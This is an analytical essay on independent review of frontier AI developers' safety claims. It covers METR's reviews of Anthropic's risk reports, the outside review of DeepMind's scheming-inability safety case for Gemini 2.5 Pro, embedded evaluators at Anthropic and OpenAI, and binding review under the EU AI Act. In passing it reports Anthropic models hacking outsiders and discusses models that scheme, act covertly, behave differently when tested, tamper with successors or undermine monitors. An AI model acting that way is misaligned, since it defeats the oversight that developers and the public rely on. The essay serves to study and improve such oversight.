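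AI companies have shown some evidence of both bias and restraint. Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after its models hacked outsiders. The company blamed a misconfiguration, which was a more flattering explanation than misaligned goals, and later retracted the claim. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better, but pointed to commercially costly decisions it had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

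The Epoch AI survey also offers some support for developers. Its participants underestimated how well AI would do on a test of hacking skill, probably partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. The companies reported them anyway. However, publishing an unwelcome score is easier than delaying a product because of it. Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, thinks competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much.

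### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including some it hadn't released. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low." Anthropic also had to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons because it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. So staff with complete access to their own safeguards can miss a problem for months.

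The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic also argues that if a model tried to do something catastrophic, the company's safeguards would probably prevent it.

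Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But they believed this mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

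Anthropic and the reviewers both rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low, but for different reasons, which the ratings alone don't show. The reviewers' main reason will stop applying as the models improve, so the two sides could later disagree. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that its models are already better at acting covertly than it believes, and that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

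The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The private evidence made them less confident in the company on this point, although a developer may say that such evidence would reassure its critics.

METR had already reached a similar verdict on another argument, Anthropic's claim in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on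 Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence from after the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests. METR thus supplied some of the first-order evidence that Anthropic's argument lacked.

The two sides disagreed more sharply in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to trigger a response before the risk becomes high, so a company that wrongly thinks it hasn't reached one may prepare too late.

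METR saw a large amount of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the data didn't settle every question. The assessment explains that much of the evidence Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to make of it. Reviewers with good access may therefore end up sharing the developer's uncertainty, which is still useful to know if the developer has been speaking confidently.

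### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one to show that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it understood its own situation and was as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini didn't have both abilities.

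In April 2026, six outside reviewers published their assessment of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues). Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

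People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favor, so the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. Two of them then checked every step of the argument, each taking half before criticizing the other's work. The team also worked out independently how the system might cause harm, searched the literature for contrary evidence, and wrote three counterarguments.

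The reviewers found gaps at almost every stage. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had only meant it as research. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm," so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident that caused losses above $1 billion. The safety case covered use inside the company, but DeepMind didn't explain which employees would use the model, or for what. These details make a large difference to the risk, because Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services that much of the world relies on.

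The reviewers also thought DeepMind had too little evidence that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had tried to hide anything. The test results were moderately good evidence that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. DeepMind had listed several doubts about its own argument but hadn't estimated how much risk they left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

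Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that DeepMind's safety case for Gemini had important shortcomings for such a high-stakes decision, but they didn't conclude that Gemini was dangerous. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument and thought the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They also concluded that even a limited outside review can find problems that change what a safety case can support.

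The reviewers set out partly to learn whether such reviews are valuable, so their favorable answer deserves some caution. They also held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, which is too strict if DeepMind meant it only as research. And some of what they couldn't find may exist inside the company. But other faults are visible without private information. For example, the published argument doesn't define severe harm, and the people who wrote it evidently didn't think this mattered enough to fix.

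### How to search for doubts and count them

Stephen Barrett, who led the DeepMind review, had also worked on how much confidence a safety case deserves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use the engineering term "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine the case's argument. They recommend explicitly assigning people inside and outside the company to find defeaters, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. The company then decides which defeaters to investigate first, based on how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

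To count the doubts, someone estimates the probability that each part of the argument is sound. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks. It had seven parts, all of which had to be right. They combined the estimates in two ways:

- Multiply the seven probabilities, which is correct if the parts are independent.
- Add up the seven doubts and subtract the total from 100 percent.

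Under both methods, 95 percent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven parts. Multiplying the confidence levels gives 0.993^7, or about 95 percent. Adding the doubts, at 0.7 percent each, gives a total doubt of 4.9 percent. If a developer is only 95 percent sure of each part, its confidence in the whole falls to about 70 percent by multiplying and 65 percent by adding.

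One well-founded doubt can therefore outweigh much careful work. Suppose a developer has reached 99.3 percent on all seven parts, and a reviewer then finds a flaw that lowers one of them to 80 percent. Multiplying the seven now gives about 77 percent. Even if the developer made the other six parts completely certain, the result would rise only to 80 percent. Its staff would do better to deal with the flaw, but they can do that only after someone notices it.

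These figures also suggest that the earlier calculations about flawed arguments were optimistic. A developer must be about 98.5 percent sure of each part of a seven-part argument to be 90 percent sure of the whole, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

The method's weak point is its probabilities, which are mostly matters of judgment. Barrett and colleagues suggest using AI language models as the expert panel, so that others can repeat the process and see the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate may still be wrong, and language models may share the same mistakes. The DeepMind reviewers tried a related method of weighing evidence and left figures out of their main findings because the inputs were too subjective. They found the discussion useful but not the results. Counting doubts seems to work well for finding the weakest part of an argument but poorly for proving that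 the risk is below 1 percent.

Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking each level of danger requires. AI developers have no such standard, so each company decides for itself how much checking is enough.

### What the reviewers' agreement is worth

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, October and November 2026. Anthropic might cite this as proof that its judgment is sound and that more reviews would be a waste of time.

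One problem is that METR has ties to Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. People who move between the two bring useful knowledge, but they may also bring the same assumptions, and then their agreement with the company would be weaker evidence. Gyges's conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check at all seems too strong as a criticism of its judgment, since METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do that.

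The cases were also ones that developers chose to share, not a random sample. Anthropic agreed to let METR see its internal reports, and reviewers could examine DeepMind's safety case only because the company had published it. A developer with a worse argument has more reason to keep it private. If these are among the better arguments in the industry, the gaps reviewers found in them are a bad sign for the rest.

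Nobody can yet show whether outside reviewers or developers judged the risk more accurately. The models that METR reviewed haven't caused a catastrophe, but even if the true risk had been 5 percent, nothing would have happened 19 times out of 20. The reviewers' smaller findings, such as a claim that Anthropic miscounted a survey answer, are easier to check because they don't depend on the true risk from its models.

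Outsiders can also be useful without being better than the developer. Suppose a company's staff find 80 percent of the serious flaws in their safety arguments, and a reviewer working alone would find only 30 percent. If the reviewer is as likely to catch the flaws the staff missed as any others, the share that everyone misses falls from 20 percent to 14. If the reviewer thinks exactly as the staff do, the company gains nothing. The reviews of Anthropic and DeepMind found faults in documents the developers considered finished, which suggests that real reviewers are somewhere between these two cases.

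It is less clear whether these findings improved any decision about a model. METR published its misalignment review three months after the report's coverage ended. The assessment of DeepMind's safety case appeared about ten months after the company's June 2025 description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, by which time DeepMind had presumably shifted its attention to newer models.

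## Which forms of outside review the disagreement supports

METR's misalignment review came too late to affect Anthropic's decisions about the models it covered. Outsiders can be involved earlier, see more and have more power. In the weakest form of review, a developer publishes its reasoning and lets anyone criticize it. It can also let outsiders test its models, audit confidential records or work inside the company. The strongest form is binding review.

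Experts agree about outside audits much more than they agree about risk. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98 percent agreed that developers should have third parties audit their models. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and didn't sort the answers by how dangerous people thought AI was, so this isn't direct evidence that people who are worried about AI agree with those who are skeptical of the risk. But support was so close to unanimous that the two groups can't have differed much among those who answered. The statement didn't specify what the auditors would see, who would pay them or whether anyone would have to obey them, which are the points companies and their critics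 now disagree on.

### Publishing the reasoning

The easiest way for a developer to find out whether its private evidence would persuade its critics is to publish it. Even a developer that thinks it can reasonably keep its view when other experts disagree has no objection in principle, since publishing doesn't require it to change its mind. Publishing also gives the people at risk some of the justification they are owed.

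Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this matters more at present than having outsiders verify safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Developers mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is awkward and legally difficult. Publication also allows review by scientists who would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff do from moving fast.

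More than 100 experts said in an open letter in September 2026 that they lack the means to verify safety. If they are right, a developer should at least make claims precise enough to be proved wrong. The claim that "the risk is low" is hard to check, but another team could refute the claim that "our monitor catches 95 percent of planted sabotage attempts" in a few weeks.

American state laws on AI risk mostly require disclosure rather than outside review. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. They must disclose how much they use outside evaluators, but the law as enacted doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice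 Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Publication is inadequate when the dispute is about the records themselves. Readers can find a bad inference in a published argument, but not a test that the company ran and left out. Some evidence also shouldn't be public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it shows some safety information to evaluators instead of publishing it because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

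### Testing the model from outside

Outside testing adds new first-order evidence. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outsiders tested for scheming, hacking skill and the ability to work alone for long periods, among other things. They used their own methods, so they were less likely to repeat the mistakes of OpenAI's staff.

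The case for outside testing doesn't depend on the equal weight view. Both camps in the 2023 forecasting study cared about the results of such tests. A developer that is sure of its model should expect the tests to go well and loses little by allowing them.

Until recently, developers often gave outside testers only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testers can't discover those by questioning the model. The attack on Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage of development, so tests of a finished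 model could not have caught it.

Apollo also notes that models may know when someone is testing them. Critics who doubted the developer's 2,000 clean trials for this reason won't find another 2,000 run by an outside evaluator much more reassuring. They would want to know how the company trained the model and how the model behaved when it had no reason to think anyone was watching. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access is of limited use without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

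### Auditing confidential records

An auditor can read material that a developer withholds from the public. For its review of Anthropic's February report, METR received five passages that the company had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Earlier in the year, METR had examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

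This is the natural answer to the argument from private evidence. It also fits the division of labor that Vermeule's examples suggested, in which the staff write the safety argument and someone else judges it.

But an audit mostly replaces the public's need to trust the developer with a need to trust the auditor. The clearest case is METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a list of what it could and couldn't discuss.

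A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't show the committee the full report or the passages it had cut. White conceded that this would make it hard for outsiders to check METR's conclusions, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic is still weighing.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. If the redacted passages would help every rival build stronger models sooner, publishing them could make the world less safe. But publishing them would also help rivals take Anthropic's customers, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive counted. The safety reason is also weaker grounds for withholding the passages from a parliamentary committee than from the public, since a committee could perhaps read them in private. The audit means that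 someone outside the company has looked at the evidence, but it doesn't let the public or their legislators see why METR reached its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the resulting models. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

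Both companies had also signed up to a weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or were about to describe their plans as part of it. Companies in the accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, and an "evaluator" could be anyone from a tester with an account to a resident inspector.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff had begun work on company equipment, with roughly the access that its own risk team has. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of a Japanese news site, explains that Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, the company decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain kinds of information.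 METR is the only evaluator at the top level, which has about the same publication rights as the middle level but much greater access.

Customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of the models are normally off limits. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require redactions in the agreed categories, and it has the final say on whether a passage falls into one. METR may then state publicly the access it actually received.

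OpenAI's arrangements, announced a month later, are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's own tests for deception and similar behavior. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides any request for more access. Transluce will get at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. It will report which requests OpenAI refused, and an unredacted copy of its findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

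| Reviewer | What it can see | What the company can cut | Whether the company can block the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anything | Yes |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees | Information in agreed categories | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Only results on internal-only models |

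In all three, the company alone decides what happens to the model.

The other three assessors at OpenAI have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to search its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model is rewarded for success) for misbehavior that the company's own monitors missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers study the inner workings of their models, which Mowshowitz thinks is closer to contract work than to assessment. He is glad that OpenAI did any of this voluntarily but concludes that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

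Several safety researchers said the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

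The limits on conversation matter because higher-order evidence about a developer is mostly evidence about people, such as who skipped a check and who was overruled, and test logs contain little of it. Apollo also can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule keeps gossip out of reports. But Feynman got the NASA engineers' risk estimates by talking to them, and under Apollo's terms he might have needed NASA's confirmation to publish them. If NASA had refused, he could at least have disclosed the refusal, as Apollo can with OpenAI.

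The earlier arguments strongly support embedding. It covers training and internal use, where outsiders are at risk but cannot see what is happening. It also gives the company's staff someone to tell when they disagree with a decision, and they are the hardest critics for a developer to dismiss as ignorant of the evidence.

Embedding evaluators in a company doesn't give them any power over its decision. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can punish the bank. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That objection is correct on Pettit's account of arbitrary power, because a company that can dismiss its inspectors is still answerable mainly to itself. Dismissing them would hurt the company's reputation, which gives METR some influence, though probably least when the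 company most wants to go ahead.

### Binding review

Someone who accepts conciliation has a reason to want outside review to be binding. If a developer is unsure of its own judgment, it should also be unsure of its judgment about when to overrule a reviewer. A steadfast developer can reject this reasoning, but it would still face the unilateralist's curse, which one careful company can't solve alone. Advisory review doesn't solve it either, because the most optimistic developer is the one most likely to ignore advice. The people at risk also have no control over a company that may disregard everything its reviewers write.

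These arguments support binding review of some questions better than others. Reviewers can determine whether a model helps novices make weapons, whether its safeguards withstand attack, or whether the company kept a commitment, reliably enough to justify stopping a release. A veto based on a reviewer's overall estimate of catastrophic risk is much harder to justify, because experts disagree widely about the size of the risk and no one has a good reason to impose one camp's estimate on everyone. Matheson's principle of moral caution doesn't justify a legal requirement either. The case for a law has to rest on the unilateralist's curse and on what developers owe the people they endanger.

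The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate the most widely capable models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and demand access to the models and their source code. The Commission can restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, or fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to any model it thinks poses a serious risk.

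This is binding, but it usually comes late. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a model goes on sale, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. A company could therefore train a dangerous system and use it internally for some time, and no European official would have the authority to stop it. An accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluation before release. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that search for qualified evaluators but can't find any.

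Some developers have asked for more outside review. Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting before release. According to White's letter, Amodei also published another essay in early December with five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep people involved in AI development. That limit would apply to internal work, which vetting before release does not cover. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Standards would help every kind of reviewer, because a reviewer who can stop a model needs a rule to apply, and each company now writes its own.

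### Who should choose the reviewers

Reviewers have opinions about AI risk too. A panel that expects catastrophe will read an ambiguous test result differently from one that doesn't, so whoever picks the panel can strongly influence the verdict. Having a neutral person choose the reviewers leads to the same dispute over who chooses that person.

Developers currently choose most of their outside evaluators and often pay them. Anthropic's definition of independence requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Anthropic is nevertheless paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, because no better source of money exists. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when announcing this arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture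 on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it a further reason not to alarm those businesses. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and office space.

A randomized trial in India gives some idea of how much this matters. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

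The changes lasted two years and came as a package:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings proved accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Even if every factory the auditors reported was over the limit, so were 56 percent of those with a clean report (52 of every 93). The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement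 didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The trial doesn't show which part of the package produced the effect. Its auditors could also be rewarded for accuracy because a second technician could repeat their measurements with the same instrument, but nobody can reward a reviewer for being right about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The closest substitute would be to plant known faults in a safety case or a set of transcripts and pay reviewers partly by how many they find. This would test their diligence, but not their judgment about faults that nobody knows how to plant. The auditors in Gujarat also knew that the factories were over the limit, whereas an AI reviewer paid by the client may sincerely believe the favorable answer,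 as the auditors in Bazerman's experiment seem to have done, and checking for lies won't correct a sincere error.

Letting critics choose the reviewers would replace the developer's influence with their own. A critic who thinks no current method can show that a model is safe could choose reviewers who would reject every model, and the review would then amount to a ban. But critics would be good at finding weak points. A developer could let them nominate one member of a panel and nominate another itself. Those two would then agree on a third, as often happens in commercial arbitration. Neither side could dictate the result, and it would be easy to see if a company rejected every possible critic.

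Choosing reviewers by lot prevents anyone from picking the panel, but a small panel can misrepresent expert opinion by chance. Suppose three in ten qualified people are seriously worried about catastrophe. A random panel of three has a 34 percent chance of including none of them. With nine members the chance falls to 4 percent, though nine experts with the right skills and no ties to any developer may be hard to find. Drawing separately from the worried and the unworried would guarantee that both are represented. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as qualified, so people would argue over who is eligible instead of who is chosen.

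A public body answers, at least indirectly, to the people at risk. The Commission picks the members of the EU's scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. But a government may want things from a company that have nothing to do with safety, and its experts may move back and forth between the regulator and the industry. The best arrangement is probably a mixture, in which a public body keeps the list of reviewers and holds the funds, the reviewers for each case are chosen from the list by lot, and developers and critics can each object to a few names.

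Both sides can respect Independence by agreeing on a selection method before they know whom it will select. This doesn't end the regress by finding someone neutral, but it doesn't have to. If a developer accepts the method but rejects the panel after learning what its members think, it has to explain what changed.

Cotra's alternative is for reviewers to publish the evidence they relied on and how they analyzed it, so that other scientists can judge whether they did the job well. Outsiders still have to trust that the reviewers aren't lying, but not that they judged every hard question correctly. Publication also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly reviewers. This works only to the extent that the evidence is public. Anthropic's redactions in November were therefore more serious than the removal of a few trade secrets would suggest, because they took away much of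 what a reader would need to evaluate METR.

### Delay, leaks, false comfort and competition law

Delay is the drawback developers mention most, and its length depends on when the review starts. Apollo's work at OpenAI will take four months and Transluce's six weeks. Companies now release major models every few months, so a four-month review that began with the finished model might end after its successor was ready. Evaluators who work inside the company from the start of training can do most of their work while the company does its own. A binding review should also have a deadline. If the reviewers miss it, they should have to justify taking longer, but their silence should not count as approval.

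Companies can also delay publication of reviewers' findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety argument is wrong, because people are relying on the argument in the meantime.

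Giving an outsider access creates another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. Anthropic limits the danger by withholding the design of its models from the six METR staff and separating those staff from their colleagues. Some of these precautions are sensible. If a leak of model weights would be a catastrophe in itself, reviewers should work on the company's machines and take no material away.

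A bad review may be worse than none if people believe it. If a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, a pass from reviewers who catch 80 percent of dangerous models lowers that chance to about 0.4 percent, but a pass from reviewers who catch 20 percent lowers it only to 1.6 percent. The two certificates might look identical, so a company that releases models only when the risk is below 1 percent could mistake the weak review for the strong one and release a model it should have held back. Reviewers therefore need to state publicly what they couldn't examine, and Apollo, METR and Transluce have all insisted on some right to do this.

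Reviewers can also grow too close to the people they review. Bank supervision, Amodei's model, has had this problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its oversight. Staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one said he had seen it begin within three weeks of starting the job. The six METR employees will share offices with people some of them may already know. Rotating the staff would help, as would a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at the company. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods," which are especially important in a field where people change sides so often.

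Competition law is a problem mainly for developers that act together. If five companies each hire an evaluator, they face little legal risk. If they agree that none will release a model until a joint panel approves it, a court could treat this as competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell, and good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept the harm done by competition as a defense. The unilateralist's curse is a reason for a shared rule. Such a rule would do the most to stop the most optimistic developer, but it is also the arrangement that developers can least safely make among themselves. A legislature could impose the rule or exempt the agreement.
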